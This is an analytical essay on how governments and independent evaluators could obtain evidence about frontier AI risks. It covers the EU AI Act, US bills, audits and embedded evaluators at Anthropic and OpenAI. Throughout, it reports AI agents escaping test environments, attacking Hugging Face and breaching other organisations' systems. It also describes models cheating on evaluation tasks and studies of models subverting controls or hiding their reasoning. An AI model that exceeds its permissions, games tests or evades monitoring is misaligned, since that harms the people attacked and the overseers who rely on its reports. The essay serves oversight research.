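The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose AI (GPAI) models to evaluate them and report serious incidents. The Act also lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, as *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, 2024) explains. The office can demand information, require safety measures, take a model off the market and fine a company up to 3 per cent of its annual sales.

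These powers took effect on 2 August 2026. The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Topics included how companies used outside experts to test their models and how they monitored models after release.

On 6 November the office sent further questions to OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. It asked how many times their AI agents (models that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision) had escaped from test environments, and which incidents had occurred in Europe. The EU commissioner Henna Virkkunen said the companies had reported incidents but the Commission still lacked an overall picture, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The Commission had learned of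 some cases from the press.

By early December, the Commission said it had sent only requests for information about the incidents and was assessing the replies. Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις* reports that Bloomberg's sources expected formal proceedings against the two companies to begin in December or January. The EU has the strongest legal right to produce its own evidence but has shown no sign of using it. Four months is a short time for a new regulator, and asking questions before deciding what to test makes sense.

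The office's authority over models in testing is also disputed. Some lawyers say the Act covers only models on the market, while the incidents happened during companies' own tests. A Commission official replied that the EU would not apply the rules during testing unless a model escaped and affected the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. Even on the official's reading, the office could use its powers over a model in testing only after it had escaped, which would be too late to prevent the first harm.

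### American state laws and the White House accord

California's Senate Bill 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to models whose training used more than 10^26 calculations. The largest developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and report "critical safety incidents" to the state. A similar New York law, the RAISE Act, was finalised in 2026 and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

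Both laws rely on developers to produce the evidence. The laws can expose a developer that breaks its own published plan, but developers can report only the incidents they notice. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison of California's law with the EU's that found two further gaps in incident reporting. Developers don't have to report near misses, although aviation regulators learn a great deal from them. There is also no way to add up related incidents that are each too small to report.

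Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. The trial in Gujarat suggests that the value of these audits will depend heavily on who chooses and pays the auditors, and on whether anyone repeats their work. An annual audit could also miss a problem that develops and does harm within weeks.

A state can also get evidence by suing, because a court can order a company to hand over documents. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, claimed that an attack by OpenAI's agents in July was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. No court has tested these allegations yet, and evidence from a lawsuit usually arrives long after the harm.

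The main federal measure is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed on 29 September 2026. It calls on companies to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. The accord is voluntary, so the government can't penalise a company that picks a lenient auditor or gives a strict one too little access.

### Who discovered the incidents of 2026

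The incidents of 2026 show how badly a system of self-reporting can work when a company doesn't know what its own agents are doing.

| Incident | How it came to light |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, on 11–13 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July. |
| Anthropic's models gained access to the systems of three organisations, in tests dating back to April | Anthropic disclosed the breaches on 30 July. |
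| An AI agent breached an Australian government website in June | The Australian government learned of it only in September. |
| Agents took unsanctioned actions during the UK AI Security Institute's own tests | The institute published its findings in July. |

OpenAI had the records of its agents' activity but did not identify the source until four days after the victim went public. A regulator that relied on OpenAI's incident reports would have received nothing before then. Stricter reporting deadlines would have made little difference, since they usually run from when the company discovers the incident. Virkkunen made the same point when she said companies were sometimes unaware of what their agents were doing.

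The Australian case also showed that a duty to report to one regulator doesn't help a victim in another country unless someone has to tell the victim too. For about three months, the government whose website an agent had breached could not check for damage or warn anyone else.

In May, the outside evaluator METR published a report based on access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that agents working inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without people's knowledge (METR, *Progress Report*, 2026). METR had not predicted the attack on Hugging Face, but it had identified this kind of danger about two months earlier, and no regulator had to respond.

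After the attack, OpenAI gave outside investigators access to its records. METR reported on 26 August that about 700 agents had taken part. The report was useful independent evidence, but it came six weeks after the attack, and OpenAI could have refused to cooperate.

Many evaluators used to test only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such a test could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it is an evaluator that wants more access to companies, but the incident's timing supports it. A model can now do harm before it is a product, which weakens the case for relying on an approval decision just before sale, as the FDA does with medicines.

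Public testers have trouble containing agents too. Schwab and colleagues report that the UK institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions against real systems or people across ten test runs. The institute's willingness to publish this makes its reports more credible. But an agency that wants its own evidence about dangerous agents needs secure facilities as well as good tests, or the testing may do harm.

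### How a score depends on counting cheats

Even independent evaluators with good access can struggle to say what a model can do. One of METR's best-known measures is the "time horizon". METR gives a model tasks that take a skilled person different amounts of time, and estimates the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

In June 2026, METR's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored attempts in which the model cheated by passing a task without properly doing it. METR did not consider the figures robust.

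An invented test shows how this can happen. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks of each length:

| Length of task | Solved honestly | Cheated | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| 8 hours | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| 32 hours | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 128 hours | 1 | 2 | 7 |

If cheating counts as failure, the model succeeds 60 per cent of the time on 8-hour tasks and 40 per cent on 32-hour tasks. Because the task lengths rise by a factor of four, the halfway point is 16 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 70 per cent at 32 hours and 30 per cent at 128 hours, which puts the time horizon at 64 hours. Leaving out the attempts with cheating gives about 40 hours. (METR fits a smooth curve to its results, but the problem is the same.)

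None of these answers is obviously right. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure could understate the model's ability, since it might have been able to do the task honestly, but counting it as a success could greatly overstate that ability. Frequent cheating is also a safety finding, and a single figure for the time horizon does not show it.

If a government had set a legal limit of, say, 100 hours, METR's estimate would not have shown whether GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded it. Officials would first have to decide how to treat cheating, and developers would have an interest in that choice. Nuclear inspectors also allow for errors, but they can estimate the size of those errors and set an alarm threshold to match.

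Other weaknesses were already known in 2024, when Paskov and colleagues noted that changing the wording or structure of a test could substantially alter a model's score, and that repeating the same test could give different results. They also pointed out that a developer might test a model with its safeguards in place even though users could cheaply remove them. Models have improved greatly since then, which makes it even harder to write difficult enough tests and to tell whether a model has seen the answers in training.

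### METR inside Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same.

Anthropic has gone further in practice by starting to give a METR team access like an employee's, as it announced on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR staff have desks, company computers and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, but they can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted material.

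Other evaluators get less access. Anthropic plans three tiers, and evaluators in the lowest do a narrowly defined study and need permission to publish it. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is in that tier and is reviewing Anthropic's assessment of chemical and biological weapons risks. The public has especially good reason to want an independent opinion on this subject, but full publication could be dangerous.

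According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners that governments place inside large banks, but admits the parallel is imperfect. The biggest difference is that bank examiners have legal powers, while METR can only publish.

METR's November study of Anthropic shows what a well-connected evaluator can find out. It examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research, which matters for safety because faster progress leaves less time to test each model. METR's staff spent 11 weeks on it and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

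METR's best estimate from benchmark scores was 1.9 times the earlier rate, but reasonable changes to the analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. In polls and interviews, Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model reported being around 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The two figures measure different things, since staff can work much faster on some tasks without speeding up the whole company as much. Even so, relying only on the employees' reports would give a very different impression of the pace.

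Outsiders can't fully check METR's conclusion because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

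A public agency would face this dilemma too. But an agency with legal access could act on evidence it couldn't publish, whereas METR's influence depends on persuading readers who haven't seen that evidence. McCandlish also said the study was separate from the programme of embedded evaluators and had begun well before it, so the study doesn't show how that programme will work.

### A public report and a private one

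METR has also been able to compare Anthropic's public and private statements. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and said a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

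The public statement accurately reflected Anthropic's central estimate, but it gave readers little idea of how close the figure was to two. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low. It also thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

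METR had been more critical of Anthropic's February report, finding in May that it did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research (METR, 2026). Among other problems, the report relied on a staff survey that was too small and too crudely worded to provide much evidence about the overall risk. METR's willingness to publish such criticism is a good sign of its independence, especially as Anthropic could choose a different evaluator next time.

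METR does not accept payment from companies for this work, though it takes free access and computing from them, according to METR's *Featured Research*. In August METR said it had raised commitments of about $71 million over six months. With this funding and no company fees, METR faces less of the pressure that fees put on the auditors in Gujarat, but it still depends on companies for access. METR reported two security incidents in 2026. It believes no sensitive information was exposed, but such incidents help explain why companies worry about sharing their secrets.

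### OpenAI's narrower pilots

OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

| Evaluator | What it will examine | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six staff for four months |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly reports to OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish findings |
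| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and later its monitoring of models | Sets its own priorities within the agreed run and access |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception | Six weeks from early December |

These are serious questions, and METR and Apollo will see evidence from training that outsiders have rarely seen. But the access falls short of what Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for further access. Transluce takes no payment, and it will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

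Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so the public won't see findings from the stage of development at which the July attack arose. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings.

Critics object most to the limits on talking to staff. Evaluators can't read OpenAI's internal messages, and if an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that interviews matter because employees point out what an outsider has missed. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects the relationships to deepen, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

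The dispute is sharper because OpenAI dismissed three employees in October, saying they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a CNBC report reposted by Formosa Deportiva. Whoever is right, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell an evaluator. Nuclear plant workers, by contrast, can take a concern to a resident inspector who has a legal right to be on site.

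Even when staff do talk, Apollo can't publish what they say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilots because OpenAI ran them voluntarily, but considers them a retreat from Altman's pledge. That seems right, though Transluce says it and OpenAI intend to follow up with broader access in early 2027.

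### Safety cases for training

OpenAI has also proposed safety cases for its training runs, in which it would argue that a model can't do serious harm during training and internal use. These safety cases would cover the period that a check just before release misses.

The proposal has apparently been partly adopted, because Transluce's agreement lets it review safety case documentation. But OpenAI writes the safety case, chooses who may examine it and decides whether to continue training. None of the four evaluators can block a training run, whereas Britain's offshore regulator could keep a rig out of use by refusing its safety case.

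Apollo's work shows what such an argument might have to prove. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes an investigation of whether models try to subvert the controls on them or on their successors. OpenAI's announcement turns this into four claims for Apollo to assess:

- Training did not reward subversion.
- Strong tests do not provoke it.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
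- People would be able to detect the reasoning behind it.

The last claim supports much of the rest. If a model could hide its reasoning, a clean record in tests and internal use would be weaker evidence, because the model might have behaved well only when it expected to be observed. Apollo plans to publish two reports, which will also list the questions it could not assess.

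## Frontier AI: the competing regulatory proposals

Most proposals for regulating frontier AI would give an outside party the right to see a company's safety evidence. The proposals differ on who that party should be, how early it should see the evidence and whether it should be able to stop a model. Some critics think most new rules should be delayed.

The US Congress may soon have to choose between competing proposals for regulating frontier AI. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November 2026 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would each create a new regulator in the Department of Commerce and let the government block dangerous models. President Trump could veto any of them. He has called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax"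 (WLRN, 2026, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*).

### Waiting for clearer evidence

The policy analyst Adam Thierer set out the general case against precaution in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014). He argues that people should normally be free to try new technologies without permission, and that governments should deal with harms as they appear, mostly through existing law. Rules designed around the worst case can also block the most beneficial outcomes, and nobody can count the useful products that were never invented because of a rule.

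Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, similarly thinks an AI catastrophe is unlikely and would by default apply existing laws to AI in each industry. He also asks what a ban on "recursive self-improvement", in which AI improves the process that produces better AI, would prohibit, and whether it would cover, for example, a developer who uses a coding agent to improve its training software. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, hopes the threat of a veto will lead to a light-touch law that addresses the main concerns without sacrificing innovation.

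Waiting to regulate makes most sense when harm is visible, limited and reversible. If a chatbot gives bad tax advice, customers complain, some sue, and the company can fix the chatbot. Waiting is much riskier if the first clear evidence of harm could be a catastrophe, or if the evidence exists only in a company's private records.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) focus on this second problem in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They agree that policy needs evidence, but argue that governments neglect some risks when they demand too much of it before acting. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. A government that wants evidence-based policy should therefore start with rules that produce evidence, such as requirements to register models and let outsiders assess them.

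This is a good reply to anyone who opposes both regulation and disclosure, but it is less helpful for deciding when the evidence justifies restricting a model. The tobacco comparison is also imperfect, because smoking was already killing large numbers of people while companies disputed the science. AI agents have attacked real organisations, but according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the incidents that leading developers have disclosed caused no widespread deaths and no damage above $1 billion.

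### The company or the model

Even a simple disclosure rule has to define whom it covers. Many laws and bills define this by the amount of computation used to train a model. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating companies instead, for example those that spend more than a set amount on AI research and development.

Supporters of regulating whole companies rather than individual models give two main reasons. First, a limit on training computation goes out of date as developers get more ability from the same amount of training. Second, much of the danger depends on a company's conduct, including how well it protects its models from theft and how it uses models it has not released. A rule for the whole company covers this conduct without anyone having to tie it to a particular model.

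The main objection to thresholds based on company size is that a small company might build something dangerous, especially as costs fall. According to Baker Botts, a framework that Anthropic published in June 2026 would cover a developer of very large models only if its yearly AI revenue exceeded $500 million or its yearly AI research budget exceeded $1 billion. A company that earned $400 million from AI and spent $900 million on AI research would be exempt, however capable its models were. A law that covered any developer that met either the model threshold or the company threshold would close this gap but include more firms.

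Any threshold also needs to be quick to change. A 2025 Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The energy secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if both houses of Congress approved it, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

### Principles that become rules

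After deciding whom to regulate, a government must decide how specific its requirements should be. It could set a broad principle, such as requiring developers to protect their models from theft, or a specific rule, such as requiring two named employees to approve every copy of a model. The specific rule is easier to enforce, but a company could comply with it fully and still leave its models open to theft by other means.

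*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends starting mostly with principles. Regulators and third parties would closely watch how developers apply them while the government urgently built up its own expertise. As officials learned which practices work, they would replace more of the principles with rules.

The recommendation rests on seven assumptions, which Schuett and colleagues list openly:

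- The risks are poorly understood and change quickly.
- Many safety practices are still new.
- Developers are best placed to invent better practices.
- Developers' incentives differ from the public interest.
- Regulators have limited expertise and information.
- Regulators can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules.
- Developers can cope with uncertainty about what the law requires.

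They accept that more rules might be better if these assumptions are wrong. The sixth assumption is the most doubtful, because an agency with little expertise may also be a poor judge, as American meat inspectors were of companies' hazard analyses.

Still, judging may be easier when several companies face the same problem. An official who could not design a good monitoring system might notice that four developers check their agents' actions within minutes while a fifth takes a week. The comparison would not help if all five systems were inadequate, so the agency would eventually need its own experts.

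Without close oversight, a principle can amount to letting companies regulate themselves. The proposal therefore depends on the government hiring those experts and on officials being willing to write firm rules after companies have got used to flexible ones.

### Supervision

Wills goes further by giving officials a right to information and broad discretion to act on it. Anyone training a model above a set amount of computation would have to submit to supervision. Developers would send regular reports on their activities, safety measures and test results, and supervisors could then ask for more information.

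At first, supervisors might mainly spread good safety practices from one developer to another. If they found a serious danger, they could delay a release, require changes to a model or, in an extreme case, revoke a company's licence. They could also learn about model abilities that a developer had not made public and how the developer was using its own AI. Evaluators working inside OpenAI and Anthropic already get some of this information, but those companies decide how much.

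The dangers that Wills acknowledges have at least partial remedies:

| Danger | Possible remedy | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Companies pay far more than the government | Offer staff public service and real authority | Many experts may still choose the money |
| Supervisors take on more and more subjects | Limit them to the largest developers and most serious risks | Legislators can widen the limits later |
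| Hackers steal companies' secrets from the agency | Inspect the most sensitive material at the company's offices | Staff can still leak what they learn |
| Officials use their discretion unfairly | Require written reasons and allow appeals | Appeals can delay urgent action |

Arbitrary power is the hardest of these problems to solve. A supervisor who can act on dangers legislators didn't foresee can also favour one developer over another, or do nothing, as Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors largely did. Clear rules would limit both kinds of abuse, but officials would first have to know what rules to write.

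### Public testers for the most critical work

Supervisors with all these powers could still rely on developers' tests. Stein and colleagues want public bodies to do the most critical testing themselves and leave the rest to private auditors under public oversight.

Stein and colleagues divide testing and auditing between public bodies and private firms, partly by how much access a test needs. In a black-box test, the tester only gives the model inputs and reads its outputs. A white-box test also gives access to the model's internal workings, and a grey-box test gives partial access. Public bodies would be directly involved in safety-critical model tests, especially grey-box and white-box ones. Private firms could do most black-box tests and check a company's management and security, since other industries already have auditors with similar skills.

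Having a public body do the tests would use scarce public experts where mistakes would be most serious and the information is most sensitive. The body could choose its own questions and would not need to please a client. It would also learn from the testing which methods work.

Stein and colleagues estimate that a large jurisdiction such as the EU or the United States might need hundreds of public employees to audit frontier AI developers. They call their staffing figures rough first approximations, partly because the size of an industry doesn't necessarily determine how many audits it needs. An agency with 300 auditors, for example, could assign 50 to each of six developers, whereas the Federal Reserve had 15 to 20 people on each of the largest banks. Stein and colleagues suggest paying the staff with a mix of public money and industry fees.

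The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would give regulators an even larger role in producing evidence. It would require the Department of Energy to test the most powerful models, in some cases using classified tests, before developers could deploy them. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and the models themselves on request. The department would have only 90 days after the bill became law to start testing.

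Critics doubt that governments can build such an agency well or quickly. *The Frontier Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act, one of the three main bills, creates its new regulator in a single line of the definitions. That official would have to set minimum standards for developers' safety plans, license auditors, and decide how much a model must change to count as substantially modified.

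The UK AI Security Institute shows that a government can hire people who write and run serious tests. But AI agents that it ran took unsanctioned actions during its own tests. A new agency would need secure computers and experienced staff before it could safely test the most dangerous models.

### Private auditors and what they can miss

Relying on private auditors could be quicker, because some already exist. In the plan by Brundage and colleagues, auditors would examine the whole company, including its security and its use of unreleased models. The four levels of assurance differ in what an auditor sees and could still miss:

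| Level | Length and rough cost | Access | What could still go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months, $300,000–$600,000 | One system and a few private documents | Undisclosed models and any deliberate concealment |
| 2 | Months, $1 million or more | Several systems, internal records and staff from different departments | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample, and sophisticated fraud |
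| 3 | Several years, perhaps several million dollars a year | All models, including their internal workings, and any company decision | Very elaborate deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
| 4 | Continuous, perhaps several million dollars a year | Full access, with tamper-evident records and surprise inspections | Entirely new ways to evade checks |

Brundage and colleagues call these cost estimates very uncertain. Even so, $5 million a year would be only 0.5 per cent of a $1 billion AI research budget. A shortage of skilled auditors, or of methods that work, is likely to be a bigger obstacle than cost.

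A particular concern is "portfolio blindness", where an auditor checks a company's best-known product and misses a more dangerous model elsewhere in its portfolio. An audit can also go out of date within days if the company gives a model a new tool or loosens a filter. The findings should therefore state the conditions under which they hold, and lapse when those conditions change.

As in Gujarat, the hardest problem is keeping auditors independent of the companies they check. Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosing financial ties, using standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and requiring a waiting period for people moving between audit firms and developers. From the third level up, someone other than the company would have to fund the audit. They also want a non-profit body that could withdraw a bad auditor's accreditation, modelled on the one that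 oversees the auditors of American public companies.

Current bills and drafts are less strict about payment. Anthropic has given members of Congress a draft that would let developers pay their evaluators directly, as long as the pay did not depend on the results, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. That condition would prevent developers from paying for a particular result, but an evaluator might still soften a report to keep a client. Under the July FRONTIER Act, the government would license the auditors, and the Government Accountability Office would report every year on whether they remained independent, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*.

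Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports compulsory audits, told AP that oversight gets harder as models become more powerful (*Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*, 2026). This is a good reason to start developing better auditing methods now, but also to doubt that an ordinary audit will be enough.

The White House has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external auditors. The deadline is only weeks away, which favours evaluators who already work with the companies and leaves little time to agree on standards.

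### Approval before release

Under approval before use, a developer would need the regulator's consent to release a model, whereas an auditor's criticism might not stop a release. The MONITOR Act, introduced by Senator Adam Schiff, would require such approval for advanced AI models. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, made a similar case in *Safe before sale* (2023), drawing on the FDA. It wanted developers to have to prove safety and regulators to examine critical evidence directly.

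Drug-style approval is attractive because a company has to produce convincing evidence before it can earn money from the product. But Carpenter doubts that frontier AI meets the conditions that make drug approval work. Users ask a general-purpose model to do millions of different things, and a developer can change the model the week after approval.

Researchers could run trials for some specific dangers, such as whether a model helps beginners with laboratory work that could contribute to a biological weapon. They could choose harmless tasks that need similar skills, randomly give half the volunteers the model and the other half an ordinary search engine, and count how many in each group succeed. As with a drug trial, the regulator could agree on the main outcome measure in advance.

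This method works poorly for the risk that a model will escape its developer's control. Researchers could not let a model escape to measure the harm, and a model that recognises a test might behave well only until the test ends. Regulators could therefore base approval on trials for some kinds of misuse, but would need more indirect evidence about loss of control.

*Safe before sale* also recommends evaluating models throughout their lives, which partly answers the objection that models change after approval. A regulator could require new evidence after each major change, but someone would have to define "major". Developers will wait for approval of trivial updates if the definition is too broad, while a definition that is too narrow could allow a small change to give a model dangerous new access without review.

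### A worrying discovery inside a company

Suppose a developer finishes a model in January and uses it only internally, to write code for the next model. The model has so far harmed nobody, but on 1 March the developer's staff find that it can break into a well-defended computer network without help, which no earlier model could do. The developer plans to apply in June for any approval it needs and to release the model in September.

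The table shows what outsiders would learn under simple versions of the proposals. The dates are for a case in which supervisors receive monthly reports and the developer does not volunteer the finding earlier.

| Proposal | Who would learn of the ability? | When? | What could they do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for clearer evidence | Probably nobody outside the company | After an incident or a leak, if ever | Sue or prosecute after harm |
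| Rules that produce evidence | A regulator, if the rules cover internal models | At the next required report | Study it, but not necessarily stop it |
| Principles | A regulator, if the developer thinks the principle requires a report | Within days, or never | Press for better safeguards |
| Supervision | The developer's supervisors | By 31 March, or sooner if they ask | Order changes or delay the release |
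| Public testing of internal models | Government testers | In January, if they test before first use and find the ability | Whatever the law allows after a bad result |
| Level 1 audit of a released product | Nobody, because the audit covers a different model | Never | Nothing |
| Level 3 audit | The auditors, then the company's board and perhaps a regulator | Probably within days | Withdraw their assurance and warn the regulator |
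| Approval before release | The approving agency | June | Refuse the release, while internal use continues |

A Level 2 audit might catch it. If the developer had 20 internal models and the auditors examined five at random, they would have a 25 per cent chance of picking this one. Their chances would be much better if they first asked the company which model was the most capable and it answered honestly.

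Regulating the company would make it easier to cover the model before release, but would not by itself require the developer to report the finding. Approval could also apply much earlier if the law required developers to get permission before using a powerful model internally, much as the FDA requires permission before a drug trial. The government would then have to review models that might never go on sale, and any delay would slow the developer's research.

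The public would probably learn little at first under any of these proposals. Describing how the model broke into the network could help criminals, so an agency or auditor would have good reason to keep the details secret. It could still disclose that it had found a serious problem and whether the company had fixed it.

How the law defines an incident could matter as much as which proposal is chosen. The July bill's "critical safety incidents" include a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, if the deception happens outside a designed test and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Frontier Act section by section*, 2026). The discovery on 1 March came from a test and involved no deception, so it would probably not count.

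If the model secretly got round its controls during ordinary work on 10 March, the developer might have to report it within 72 hours. The developer would first have to notice, and OpenAI took days to notice that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that a revised bill would add disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement. Those requirements could cover this model sooner, because it writes code for its successor, but only if the law defines what self-improvement includes, a question Lorica raises.

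Anthropic's draft has a higher threshold for intervention. A court could halt a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent danger of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or severe injuries. The danger would also have to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model evading its developer's control. A court might not be able to halt a model that can break into networks but remains securely inside the company. The danger would be easier to prove once someone stole the model or it escaped, but by then it would also be harder to stop.

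### How much risk, and how much competence

Much of the disagreement comes from different estimates of the danger and of how far regulators could reduce it. Suppose new oversight costs the economy $5 billion a year, mainly by delaying useful models, and a disaster would cost $1 trillion. If the oversight reduces the yearly chance of disaster by a tenth, it is worth the cost only when the chance without it is above 5 per cent (0.05 × 0.1 × $1 trillion = $5 billion). If competent regulators could halve the chance, that threshold would fall to 1 per cent.

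Someone would reject both versions if they put the yearly risk at 0.1 per cent, accept both at 10 per cent, and at 2 per cent decide according to whether the regulators are effective. Nobody has a reliable count of AI disasters from which to calculate the risk, so people have to rely on judgement. Amodei has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at 1 in 4, according to AP, while Lorica thinks a catastrophe is unlikely.

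The proposals also depend on the tests to different degrees. A regulator that approves models before release needs test results good enough to justify a yes or no. Without such results, supervisors and auditors can still do some useful work, such as checking whether a company protects its models from theft or keeps proper records of what its agents do, but they would struggle to say how dangerous a model is.

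The July FRONTIER Act defines acceptable protection as enough to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Auditors would have to estimate both, and current tests give them little basis for estimating the risk, so critics can fairly ask how officials would enforce the standard. Poor tests weaken the case for precise legal limits, but they are also a reason to distrust confident claims of safety, which strengthens the case for giving outsiders more access.

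### Who may stop a model

The proposals disagree most about whether official discretion or a slow response is the greater danger. The July FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development in response to an "imminent catastrophic risk". Wills would let supervisors intervene earlier and for more reasons. Anthropic's draft would require the Department of Commerce to ask a federal judge for an order, and would bar every other federal agency from halting a model on its own.

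There are good reasons to involve a judge. According to Lau and colleagues, Trump and Vice President JD Vance pressed the directors of the chipmaker Nvidia in November 2026 to reinstate its chief executive, and the board did so. An administration willing to intervene in one company's leadership might also use a power to suspend AI development against a developer it disliked, or spare one it favoured.

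But the attack on Hugging Face lasted only from 11 to 13 July. Anthropic's draft gives evaluators up to 72 hours to report an imminent risk to the department. Even if an evaluator had noticed the attack on the first day, the report could have arrived after the attack ended, and a judge would still have had to hear the case. The attack also might not have met the draft's threshold for harm.

A law could let officials suspend a model immediately for, say, seven days, and require a judge's approval for anything longer. This would limit the damage from an unfair order while giving the government time to act in an emergency. Officials would still need to know that the model existed and understand what it was doing.
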